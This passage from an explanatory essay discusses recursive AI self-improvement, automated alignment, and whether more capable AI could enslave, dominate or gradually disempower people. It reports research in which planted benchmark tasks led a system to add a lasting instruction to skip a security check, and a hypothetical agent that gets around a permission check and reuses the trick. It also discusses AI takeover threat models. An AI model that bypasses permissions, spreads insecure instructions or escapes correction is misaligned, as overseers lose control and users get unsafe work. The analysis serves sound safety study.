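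A second experiment followed a fault through several successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one AI agent rewrites another's instructions and can also rewrite its own method for doing so. The researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that the system used to judge its progress. The tasks led the system to add a permanent instruction to skip a standard security check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

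The clean benchmark evidently did not correct the fault, as one would expect if it did not test for that kind of insecurity. This supports the view that repeated improvement removes the errors people test for but can leave others in place. However, the researchers planted this fault themselves, as a written instruction that someone looking for it could read and delete. An unwanted aim in a model's weights would be much harder to find.

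Gong and colleagues describe how such a fault could also spread. Suppose a coding agent gets around a permission check to finish a task. If it keeps no record of the trick, the fault does not spread. If it saves the trick as a reusable skill and earns high scores with it, it will use the trick again, and a model trained on its work may learn to do the same. If the system also revises the tests that decide which changes to keep, it may reinforce its own blind spots, which would be one way for λ to exceed 1. But Gong and colleagues warn that finding the same fault in several descendants does not prove that they inherited it, because each may have picked it up separately from the same source.

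Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift directly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering, and let it improve its work for up to twenty rounds. After each round they calculated a "Goal Drift Index" from changes in the output's meaning (38 per cent of the index), statistical patterns, structure and vocabulary (12 per cent).

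Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in programming and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, but by only 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. Average drift was 0.335, below the researchers' danger level of 0.44. Drift rose at first and mostly levelled off after three to five rounds, although 68 of the tasks showed an upward trend. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules came from the truthfulness tasks, and more than half involved made-up information.

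The study's finding that drift levels off is only weak evidence for a λ below 1. The process stopped whenever a task's drift passed its danger level, so the low average is partly a result of the design. The index also measures how much the output changed, and correcting a wrong answer changes the output a lot without changing the model's goals. The model appears to have been revising its answers rather than training successors. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

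No published experiment described here has followed the aims of powerful AI systems through a long series of successors that they built themselves. The existing work shows that inherited faults can persist and that testing can miss them, but not whether such faults would usually grow.

### Leaving alignment to the machines

If people eventually cannot follow the chain, AI could do the alignment research for them, much as Good hoped. In the modern version of the idea, people would carefully align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, then have it work out how to align the next one. The first system could run far more experiments than a human team and might notice faults that people would miss.

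Claude's partial success in Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers and strong students is some evidence that AI can help. But the agents in that experiment had a score they could try to raise. Whether a system's real aims match what people want is much harder to score, and an AI researcher that optimised a poor score could produce reassuring but false results. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving take the sceptical side in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

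Conitzer accepts that help from capable AI is a good idea, but he considers fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do this research, start the chain, and take no further part, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't, and nothing they do later can change that. Building the automated researcher is therefore "the last bit of alignment work we do". He allows one possible exception, a system that could simulate human beings faithfully and consult the simulations, but nobody can build one today. A less faithful simulation would rely on the machine's own model of people, and getting that model right is part of the makers' original alignment work.

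People's last piece of alignment work, on a system slightly more capable than themselves, may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, so the plan could still be an improvement. But it would concentrate the risk in a single decision. Conitzer doubts that people could do this work well when they don't yet understand what they are trying to prevent. In the past two years, leading models have failed in ways he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated, and people could respond because they were still involved. He calls relying on an automated process to keep us safe a "Hail Mary", though he thinks it would be better than nothing if the chain were going to start anyway.

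His objection is much weaker if people keep checking the research and can still stop it. But fast progress gives them a reason to check less, and checking gets harder as the AI becomes more capable.

### A human decision at every step

An alternative is to require human approval for each successor. Suppose again that each handover has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but that people examine the new system before it builds anything, catch four out of five failures, and can try again when they catch one. The chance of an undetected failure then falls to about 1 per cent per handover, and the chance of getting through twenty handovers rises from 0.36 to 0.82. If people catch only one failure in five, it rises to just 0.44.

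Whether human approval would work therefore depends on how much people still understand. Conitzer compares the situation to that of a judge deciding whether to grant bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk" without a clear explanation. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people would find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI about an even more capable successor.

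In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One participant left because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

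Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining three different outcomes. In the first, AI becomes much better at the digital work it already does. In the second, it also acts in the physical world, running factories and robots, but still reasons in ways that people can follow. In the third, it thinks in concepts that people can't grasp. He compares people in the third case to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to go to the park before dinner, but it can't help with the move. Human approval could be a safeguard in the first two cases but would mean very little in the third.

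Governments have begun to call for human control throughout AI development. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek human control "at every level" (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

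Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world needs to move faster. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that, as of February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling in under five months. At that pace, the length would grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit.

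Some companies have slowed down on their own. On the day Burnham spoke, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. A delay is useful if researchers can find and fix problems during it, but six weeks is very little time to develop the missing theory of how trained systems behave in new conditions. A company that delays may also lose its lead if its rivals don't slow down. WSOC-TV notes that President Donald Trump, who has made winning the AI race with China a priority, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

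### Why rivals might proceed anyway

Conitzer uses game theory to ask why two companies or countries might both start a chain that they consider dangerous. In his model, a side that starts a chain gains a benefit of 1, and the other side gains nothing from it. A single chain also does expected damage r to each side. He considers two extreme cases. In one, two chains are twice as dangerous as one. In the other, the second chain adds no danger, because either such chains always end in disaster or they never do. The table gives the payoffs for one side, and the other side is in the same position.

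| Company | Rival | Payoff if the risks add up | Payoff if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | Proceeds | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Proceeds | Refrains | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Refrains | Proceeds | −r | −r |
| Refrains | Refrains | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the risks add up and r is 3/4. Whatever the rival does, the company gains 1/4 by proceeding, because it gets a benefit of 1 and suffers extra damage of 3/4. The rival reasons in the same way, so both proceed and each ends up with −1/2, although each would have had 0 if both had refrained. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which sensible choices by each side leave both worse off. Each side would gain by breaking a promise to refrain, so they would need an agreement with penalties.

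The dilemma arises only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both sides are better off if both proceed. Above 1, a company that proceeds does itself more harm than good, so it should refrain even if its rival goes ahead. Anyone who thinks that recursive self-improvement is extremely dangerous, and that the risks add up, therefore can't justify proceeding by pointing to a rival.

The excuse is better if a second company proceeding adds no further risk. With r at 3/2, a company whose rival proceeds gets −1/2 if it proceeds too and −3/2 if it refrains, because it faces the danger either way but gets the benefit only by proceeding. If the rival refrains, the company does best to refrain as well. Both companies proceeding and both refraining can therefore last, because neither company can improve its result by changing its choice alone.

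Conitzer compares this to two people who like candles and live in separate halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if the house is flammable, one person's candles are enough to burn it all down, so each may think it pointless to give up candles while the other still lights them.

In this version, each side mainly needs confidence that the other is holding back. Conitzer's payoffs imply that a company should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will proceed is below 1 − 1/r. That limit is one in three when r is 3/2 and 90 per cent when r is 10, so the argument that somebody else will do it anyway gets weaker as the danger grows. Outside inspections could provide some of this confidence. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are a precedent, but rivals would have to accept similar inspections.

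The model leaves out some reasons a real company or government might proceed. It assumes that both sides agree about r and that their chains are equally dangerous. But a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals may think the world will be safer if it succeeds first, and several companies can believe this at once. The model also assigns a payoff of zero to a side whose rival succeeds, although a government might regard a rival's success as a disaster in itself.

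Conitzer suspects habit also plays a part. In his story, the neighbours used to light tiny candles, which never caused a fire. When the shops suddenly sell only very large ones, both keep lighting them because each expects the other to. AI companies have similarly grown used to releasing a better model whenever they can. He thinks the companies, like the neighbours, should be able to agree on the safer course, but warns that the comparison makes the danger sound better understood than it is.

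## Would humans become slaves?

If a chain of successors permanently escaped human control, people would not necessarily become its slaves. Whether Claim 4 is true depends partly on what "slave" means. Machines could force people to work for them, or hold unchecked power over people without ever making them do anything. People could also depend on machines so heavily that they lost their say in where their societies were heading. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

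### Butler and Čapek

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, who later wrote *Erewhon*. Butler suggested that machines were evolving much as animals do, and that people were creating their own successors. He wrote that people would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. The blog Rough Type reprints the letter in full.

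Butler expected machines to treat people kindly rather than conquer them, because machines need people to build, feed and repair them. People also need machines, he wrote, and every day more people become "slaves" who spend their lives tending them. He ended by calling on people to destroy every machine at once. If they couldn't, he wrote, this proved that they were already enslaved and "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. In *Erewhon* (1872), he described a society that had destroyed most of its machines for similar reasons. He may have meant its chapters on machines partly as a satire on bad arguments from analogy.

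Butler's proof is incomplete because people can depend on something without obeying it, as a city depends on its sewers to prevent epidemics. His letter is still a good early description of how people might lose their independence without a fight.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a company manufactures artificial workers, whom humans use as slaves until they revolt and kill almost everyone. The robots spare one man, a builder who works with his hands as they do, and put him to work.

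### Forced labour

It isn't obvious why a machine more capable than people would want their work. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives two reasons why a system might seek power over people. Their labour could help it reach its goals, and people under its control could not switch it off or build a rival. Only the first is a reason to make people work. For the second, the system might only need to deny people a few dangerous technologies.

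A machine could be better than people at everything and still gain from their work, by the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 pages of code or pick 100 crates of fruit, while a person can write 1 page or pick 10 crates. The machine gives up a page of code for each crate it picks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a page. If they trade at half a page per crate, she can spend an hour picking 10 crates and exchange them for 5 pages, instead of writing 1 page herself. The machine gets 10 crates for 5 pages, instead of giving up 10 pages to pick them itself.

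Both sides gain from trade, so a superior machine might still deal with people. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the person can live on her earnings. Suppose anyone can run another copy of the machine for 10 units an hour. The copy picks 100 crates in that time, so 10 crates cost 1 unit. The person picks 10 crates an hour, so nobody will pay her more than 1 unit for an hour's work. If her food, housing and other upkeep cost 2 units for each hour she works, her pay covers at most half of it. She would need another income, such as savings, rent or payments from the state.

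With the same numbers, an owner would also have no motive for slavery, since they would spend 2 units on upkeep to get 1 unit of work. Forced labour makes sense only if people's work is worth more than their upkeep and the cost of guarding them. Suppose instead that an hour's work is worth 3 units, upkeep costs 2 and guarding costs 0.5. The owner gains 0.5, while an employer who pays a wage of 2.2 gains 0.8 and doesn't have to worry about a revolt. Force would be more profitable only if free workers could secure a wage above 2.5, or if guarding became much cheaper, as it might with AI surveillance.

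Bales describes a similar condition as a "Goldilocks zone", in which an AI system is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough that their labour is useful to it and they could threaten it. Some systems may pass through this zone if AI improves gradually. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower people might also be able to do without them. Even a system in the zone might prefer to trade with people, because they could retaliate against force using other AI systems they still controlled.

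The strongest argument that AI would force humans to work is that AI abilities are uneven. A system might be superb at hacking and persuasion long before it had robots that could repair a power line. It would then need people to do physical work, and it might be able to threaten them. Even so, a system with access to money could hire people instead, and it might not have to reveal that they were working for an AI.

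In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people around. He says machines do best in a cold vacuum, so Earth has little to offer them apart from its people and the materials people extract. In his view, a fairly dim AI could persuade people to build power stations and chip factories, mine rare minerals and put monitors everywhere while believing it was their own idea. He jokes that people are already doing this, cheaply and with enthusiasm.

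People are useful to the growth of AI today because they still supply its chips and electricity, but calling them its servants stretches the word. Engineers build data centres because companies pay them, and the companies expect to sell the results to other people.

People might not stay useful to an AI, either. Stock describes how an AI could get rid of humanity, though he doesn't expect this to happen. It would spend a century helping people automate everything, then switch itself off without warning. He imagines 95 per cent of the population dying within months, after which the machines would restart. Robots could do all the work by then, so the AI would no longer need servants.

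Many of those most worried about AI expect extinction rather than enslavement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI need neither hate nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms" that it can use for something else. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that people might be a threat to a superintelligence and would certainly be a physical resource. On this view, a machine whose goal was to get as much computing power as possible would take the land and energy people live on rather than put them to work in its factories.

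This argument also needs a strong premise, that the system's goals are extremely broad. Bales distinguishes narrow goals, such as advising within the next minute on whether to buy a share, from broad ones, such as making as much money as possible, for ever and by any means. Only a system with extremely broad goals would have a reason to take everything. If it also had the power to do so, extinction would indeed be more likely than slavery, because keeping people alive would use resources it could use for those goals. If a system's goals were modest, neither outcome would follow.

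### A kind master

A person can also be a slave without doing any work. The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old account of freedom called republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. He argues that a slave with an easy-going master might go for years without interference and still be a slave, because the master could change his mind at any time. This is his objection to a common rival view, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

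On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without having to take account of the other's interests as the other understands them. It does not have to actually interfere. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that a slave will adjust his behaviour to suit his master if he expects the master to intervene otherwise, so the master controls him without doing anything.

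Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would make us slaves. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that even if the owners were kind, the pets would be free only for as long as the owners allowed it. He takes from Pettit the test that citizens of a free republic can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Nobody could do that with a machine that could treat them however it liked.

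An obvious reply is that a guardian bound by our wishes does not dominate us. Suppose a woman who finds it hard to save tells her bank to release her money only after thirty days' notice. When the bank refuses her an immediate withdrawal, it interferes with her choice, but it is following her own instructions, and she can cancel the arrangement. Likewise, a superintelligence might stop people from doing things only under rules they had chosen and could change. It would then be their servant, however much more intelligent it was.

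Pettit's account supports this reply, because it allows interference that the people affected can control. The laws of a democracy restrict its citizens without enslaving them, since the citizens can challenge the laws and remove the government. Sparrow concedes that an AI might carry out human decisions in this way, but he thinks people would also need the power to stop it if they disagreed with what it was doing. People are still at a machine's mercy if only its own goals keep it from harming them.

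Sparrow allows that people might remain free if the machine were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he points out that making its motives permanent could also make permanent a mistake about what people's interests are. He also wonders whether a machine with such limits would still be an agent. Luck (2024) has a good answer to this last point in *Freedom, AI and God*. Most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less capable of acting.

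So the reply works if something besides its own goodwill constrains the guardian. For an ordinary institution, that might be an election or a court. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that these remedies may fail with superintelligence. People can tolerate powerful unelected bodies because they can still monitor, challenge and overrule them. If the domination comes from the gap in ability, replacing officials or rewriting the rules will not remove it. According to the paper, Pettit did not design his theory for a case like this, so applying it may take new theoretical work.

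In this sense, Claim 4 follows almost directly from Claim 3. A system that nobody can correct or stop, and that can interfere in people's lives at will, dominates them whatever its goals. But domination comes in degrees. An AI with unchecked power over a city's traffic lights would dominate the city's drivers only slightly, and it would be odd to call them slaves.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this would have to be bad. He points out that God, as philosophers usually conceive of God, would also have irresistible power over everyone, and many people would like God to exist. He then imagines two futures in which technology has corrupted humanity and people decide to attack alien civilisations before they can become a threat. In one, the AI can't act against human wishes, and humanity destroys or dominates every other conscious being. In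 the other, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although the people in it are less free.

The example shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters. But Luck stipulates that the AI interferes only when it is right to do so. Real people would have to decide whether to trust such a system before they knew how it would use its power, and they could not take the power back if they were wrong. Luck isn't especially confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

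### Losing influence bit by bit

Butler's idea of dependence has a modern successor in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved slowly and no system ever tried to seize power. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve human interests fairly well, both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without people, who therefore have to be kept alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. AI could weaken people's control over these systems and make the systems less dependent on them.

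The argument starts with the economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives companies a reason to provide it. If AI does the work more cheaply, less of the money goes to workers. Strikes and boycotts also become less effective, because employers can replace strikers and boycotters have less to spend. Companies also come under pressure to let AI make their decisions, since a firm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every job, so early prosperity could be misleading.

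People might get richer in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose they start with all of the income, and their income then doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. Their share falls to 2 per cent. They could still live very well as long as prices stayed low, but AI companies might want the same land and energy. If the price of land rose thirtyfold, a household that used to spend a tenth of its income on land would need one and a half times its new income to keep the same plot.

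Culture has always needed people to spread it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit would weaken if machines produced and passed on most stories, news and advice. Ideas could then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not the ideas benefit people. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted its conversations online, these became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

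This could happen even while people still take part in cultural life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working alone will first have to compete with people who use AI assistants. If the assistants subtly change what their users say and value, and these teams still win because they work faster, important work could drift away from human values even though people still put their names on it.

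The last step would be for governments to need their citizens less. Governments have relied on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and so have had a reason to educate them and listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines could ignore its people more safely. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to find out what their rights were.

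Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from their citizens' work. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after their citizens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are mostly fairly well off but have little say over their governments. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before the oil was found and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are already strong.

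These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising. If a government responds to unemployment by giving everyone an income, people become dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because the result comes from everyone's choices together.

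### How strong is the argument from dependence?

Critics have questioned whether gradual disempowerment is likely and whether it would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The paper also says that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and it asks why people could not deal with the problems as they arise.

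The second objection has the same weakness as Luck's. It might justify people losing influence, but it doesn't show that they would keep it. The third is more promising because a gradual process gives warnings. Rising unemployment among voters, for instance, would probably become a political issue long before the last job disappeared. Whether the response came in time would depend on how much power voters still had and whether a booming economy hid the danger.

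*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to a similar worry by noting that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The right to vote does not legally depend on having a job, and in many democracies retired people have a great deal of political influence although they do little paid work. This suggests that people do not always lose their influence when they stop being economically useful. But retired people live among human workers, soldiers and officials, including many of their own children. Nobody knows how well elections would protect people if the state could function without any of them.

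People could also keep their influence by owning the machines, directly or through pension funds. As a reason for doubt, Kulveit and colleagues note that the English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, owning shares in today's companies may not help if new ones grow much faster.

Another weakness is the assumption of steady progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios generally combine uninterrupted improvement in AI with a slow loss of human influence. Yet people who are losing their jobs and influence might interrupt that improvement. Local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a country that slowed AI development might fall behind its rivals, so any limits would have to be international.

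The argument establishes a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism would lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful test, which is that people must lose both effective influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. A country that let AI run its power grid while still training engineers and practising manual operation every year would depend on AI but could take back control. If it let the engineers retire without replacing them, regaining control would become harder every year, even if no law changed.

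### What each kind of servitude requires

Higher intelligence is not enough for any of the three. Bales argues that machines could gain power without people losing it, because the power to do things is different from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains a great deal of power to do things, and so do her patients. Anyone who claims that powerful AI would disempower people has to explain how it would get its power or what it would do with it. For example, it might take resources that people need.

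The table shows what each kind of servitude requires besides intelligence, with extinction through indifference for comparison.

| Outcome | Goals that conflict with ours | Power to act | A use for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | Yes | Yes, enough to coerce people | Yes, and force must pay better than trade |
| Domination | No | Yes, with no human check on it | No |
| Loss of influence through dependence | Not necessarily | Yes, but people may hand it over | No, since it comes largely from people's work losing its value |
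| Extinction through indifference | Yes | Yes | No |

Forced labour therefore requires the most conditions to hold. It is also hard to reconcile with gradual disempowerment, because it requires that machines depend on human labour, while gradual disempowerment happens because they don't. Both could occur at different times or in different jobs, but evidence that AI can replace human workers counts against AI enslaving them.

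*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, shows how little the most pessimistic arguments about AI rely on slavery. Dung argues that people will probably be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that competition will lead them to build it, and that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is hard. He also argues that disempowering humanity would be useful to AI with many different goals. His argument doesn't require the AI to have any use for people afterwards, and he counts extinction as one form of disempowerment.

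People could also lose their say over most of the future without becoming anyone's servants. In one of Bales' examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and build a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and decide what happens there. He calls this disenfranchisement and leaves open whether it would be bad enough to count as disempowerment.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. That is a good reason to doubt forced labour and extinction through indifference, since both require machines with harmful goals. It is less reassuring about the other two outcomes, because a machine with modest and even friendly goals could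 still hold power that nobody could take back.

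## What do the analogies show?

Nobody has yet lived alongside a machine that is better than people at nearly everything, so people argue about the prospect by analogy. Early examples include Turing's pupil, Wiener's Greek slave, and Butler's horse and dog. Some of the best-known analogies conflict. Humans' power over gorillas suggests that the more intelligent party takes over, but babies' influence over their parents suggests that the less intelligent party can get its way.

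*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* explains how such arguments work with an example: cigarettes might do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so governments should also regulate AI, which might do more harm than good too. The argument works only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough in the ways that matter. The fact that nobody can smoke AI doesn't weaken the argument, but it would be weaker if governments regulated cigarettes only because nicotine is addictive.

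Four questions help to test a comparison:

1. What happened in the known case?
2. What mechanism made it happen?
3. Would the same mechanism operate between people and AI?
4. Which differences would change the result?

The mechanism is the most important part, because a difference matters only if it affects the mechanism.

### Gorillas

The "gorilla problem" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy over more intelligent machines. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line by chance about 10 million years ago. Humans developed much bigger brains, and gorillas now survive only where people leave them enough forest. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species, so if we build systems with superhuman intelligence, we will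 have to keep power forever over systems more powerful than we are.

The comparison with gorillas is most useful for showing that a species can lose control of its future without having an enemy. Farmers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the gorillas. People don't make gorillas work for them, so the comparison illustrates domination rather than forced labour. There are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas because people decided to protect them, and the number could fall again if people changed their minds.

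The weak point of the analogies is the assumption that intelligence by itself leads to dominance. If it did, the more intelligent of any two species would dominate the other. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. It adds that a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. In *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, AI Impacts rates the argument as "somewhat suggestive" but apparently invalid, though it thinks somebody might be able to construct a valid version.

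One possible repair is that humans dominate because they build on each other's knowledge and act together in large numbers. A gorilla could easily overpower a lone human without tools. AI systems could have a stronger form of this advantage, since a company can copy everything a model has learned to another computer. But only one species has ever become dominant in this way, so the repaired argument rests on a single case. People would also be better placed than gorillas because we can read what the machines read and use some machines to check others, while gorillas can't read human books or use human tools.

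Another difference is that gorillas did not design us. They could not decide what early humans would want, test a few in an enclosure, or choose not to produce any more. Russell makes a similar point in *Human Compatible* when he compares superintelligent AI to an advanced alien civilisation, noting that we have some say over AI. Developers do not fully understand the systems they train, which limits this advantage. But it is large enough that the gorilla comparison is a better guide to what happens after people lose control than to whether they will lose it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the comparison and says that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans", but he also calls it very far from airtight logic.

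### Mothers, babies and cleverer children

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, offered a more hopeful comparison at a conference in August 2025. A mother is far more intelligent than her baby, but the baby controls much of what she does. Hinton called this the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He wants companies to build AI that cares for people as a mother does. He expects most of these systems to keep their maternal instincts, because they would not want us to die.

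A baby's cry brings its mother running because she cares about the baby, but it would not make a hungry tiger help. Mammals evolved this care because infants that didn't receive it died.

A baby has very little control in the sense of Claim 3. It can get its mother to feed it, but it can't correct her if she gives it the wrong medicine. It does well because her aims are good, so the comparison is about alignment. Hinton made this clearer later, when TechCentral.ie quoted him as saying that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". With this proposal, he largely accepts Claim 3 and tries to make the outcome good anyway.

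Machines that cared for humans with maternal instincts would be a good outcome, but it is unclear whether people could build them. Hinton said he didn't know how, Entrepreneur reports. Evolution had millions of years to develop these instincts, yet in many species some mothers abandon or kill their young. Adoption gives Hinton's analogy some support, since it shows that people can care deeply for a child who doesn't carry their genes. It also partly answers TechCentral.ie's objection that the metaphor assumes care is feminine, because fathers adopt too.

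Babies also grow up. Parents have almost unchecked power over a small child for a few years, and good parents use it to make the child independent. People would not outgrow a superintelligence, so they would have to rely on its kindness permanently.

A related comparison treats AI as humanity's child. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called the machines of the future our "mind children". Many parents have children more intelligent than they are, and those children rarely turn on them. As adults, the children don't usually obey their parents, but many look after them in old age.

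This happy result depends on a good upbringing, a shared human nature that makes attachment possible, and the years parents and children spend together while the parents are stronger. Even then, the law has to protect frail parents from the minority of children who would take their money. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a baby chimpanzee with their own infant son for nine months, treating the two as similarly as they could. The chimpanzee learned to obey simple requests but never learned to speak. An upbringing that works on a child may work differently on another kind of mind. AI models share many of our concepts because they learn from an immense amount of human writing, but they may not share our attachments.

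Children who are more intelligent than their parents are some evidence for Claim 1, although parents don't design a child's brain. These children are no evidence for Claim 2, because a chain of successors requires the gains to accumulate. If every generation's intelligence varied over the same range, about half of all children would surpass their mothers by chance, but the average would never rise.

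### Evolution and contraception

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. MIRI researcher Nate Soares uses this to argue that developers can train a system for one aim and get a system with other aims.

Natural selection gave our ancestors desires, such as the desire for sex, that usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time, rather than the goal of having as many descendants as possible. Contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children. People who learn about evolution understand what it selected them for, but they rarely decide to have as many children as they can as a result. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that a system can understand what its maker was selecting for without adopting it as a goal. The laboratory experiment with the agent that ignored the coin already showed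 that training can produce the wrong aim.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replies that developers have much closer control over training than evolution had over us. Selection could change only the genes, through who survived and had children, so it could not reward a person for one good decision. Developers can score individual answers, examine the network and retrain it if they dislike the result.

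Evolution also corrects problems very slowly. The contraceptive pill has been on sale for less than three generations. Suppose that a tenth of people wanted large families and had twice as many children as everyone else, and that their children always inherited the wish. They would make up 18 per cent of the population after one generation and 78 per cent after five, which would take well over a century. A developer who noticed a similar fault in a model would not have to wait that long.

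Pope's reply is strong for faults that developers notice but weaker for those they miss. Conitzer cites recent work on reasoning models whose own reasoning could lead them to override their safety training after developers had given them harmless further training in reasoning. Supervision may also get worse from one system to the next if people understand each system less well than the one before.

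Pope also points out that each person's brain learns afresh during their lifetime, so prehistoric and modern people are the results of separate rounds of learning in different environments. The contraception example therefore does not show a single trained system changing its behaviour when its environment changes.

He is right, but the correction makes the comparison more relevant to a chain of successors. Human genes have changed little since people lived by hunting and gathering, yet people now have very different ambitions. If each machine trained the next by the same method but with new data, the successors might also develop different aims.

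### Dogs and ants

Conitzer's dog can't usefully advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The owner may love the dog and want to do what it would prefer, but the dog doesn't know what a country is. More obedience or kindness would not solve this problem.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer develops the idea through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes the humans follow the ants' wishes faithfully and asks whether the ants could direct them well. The table lists six of the arrangements he considers.

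| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but learn nothing about disease, and colonies collapse |
| Anything that gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them near the colonies to kill them |
| Study freely, but only give the ants information | They can point out food and predators, but can't explain an infectious fungus |
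| Study freely, but act only in ways the ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal treatment |
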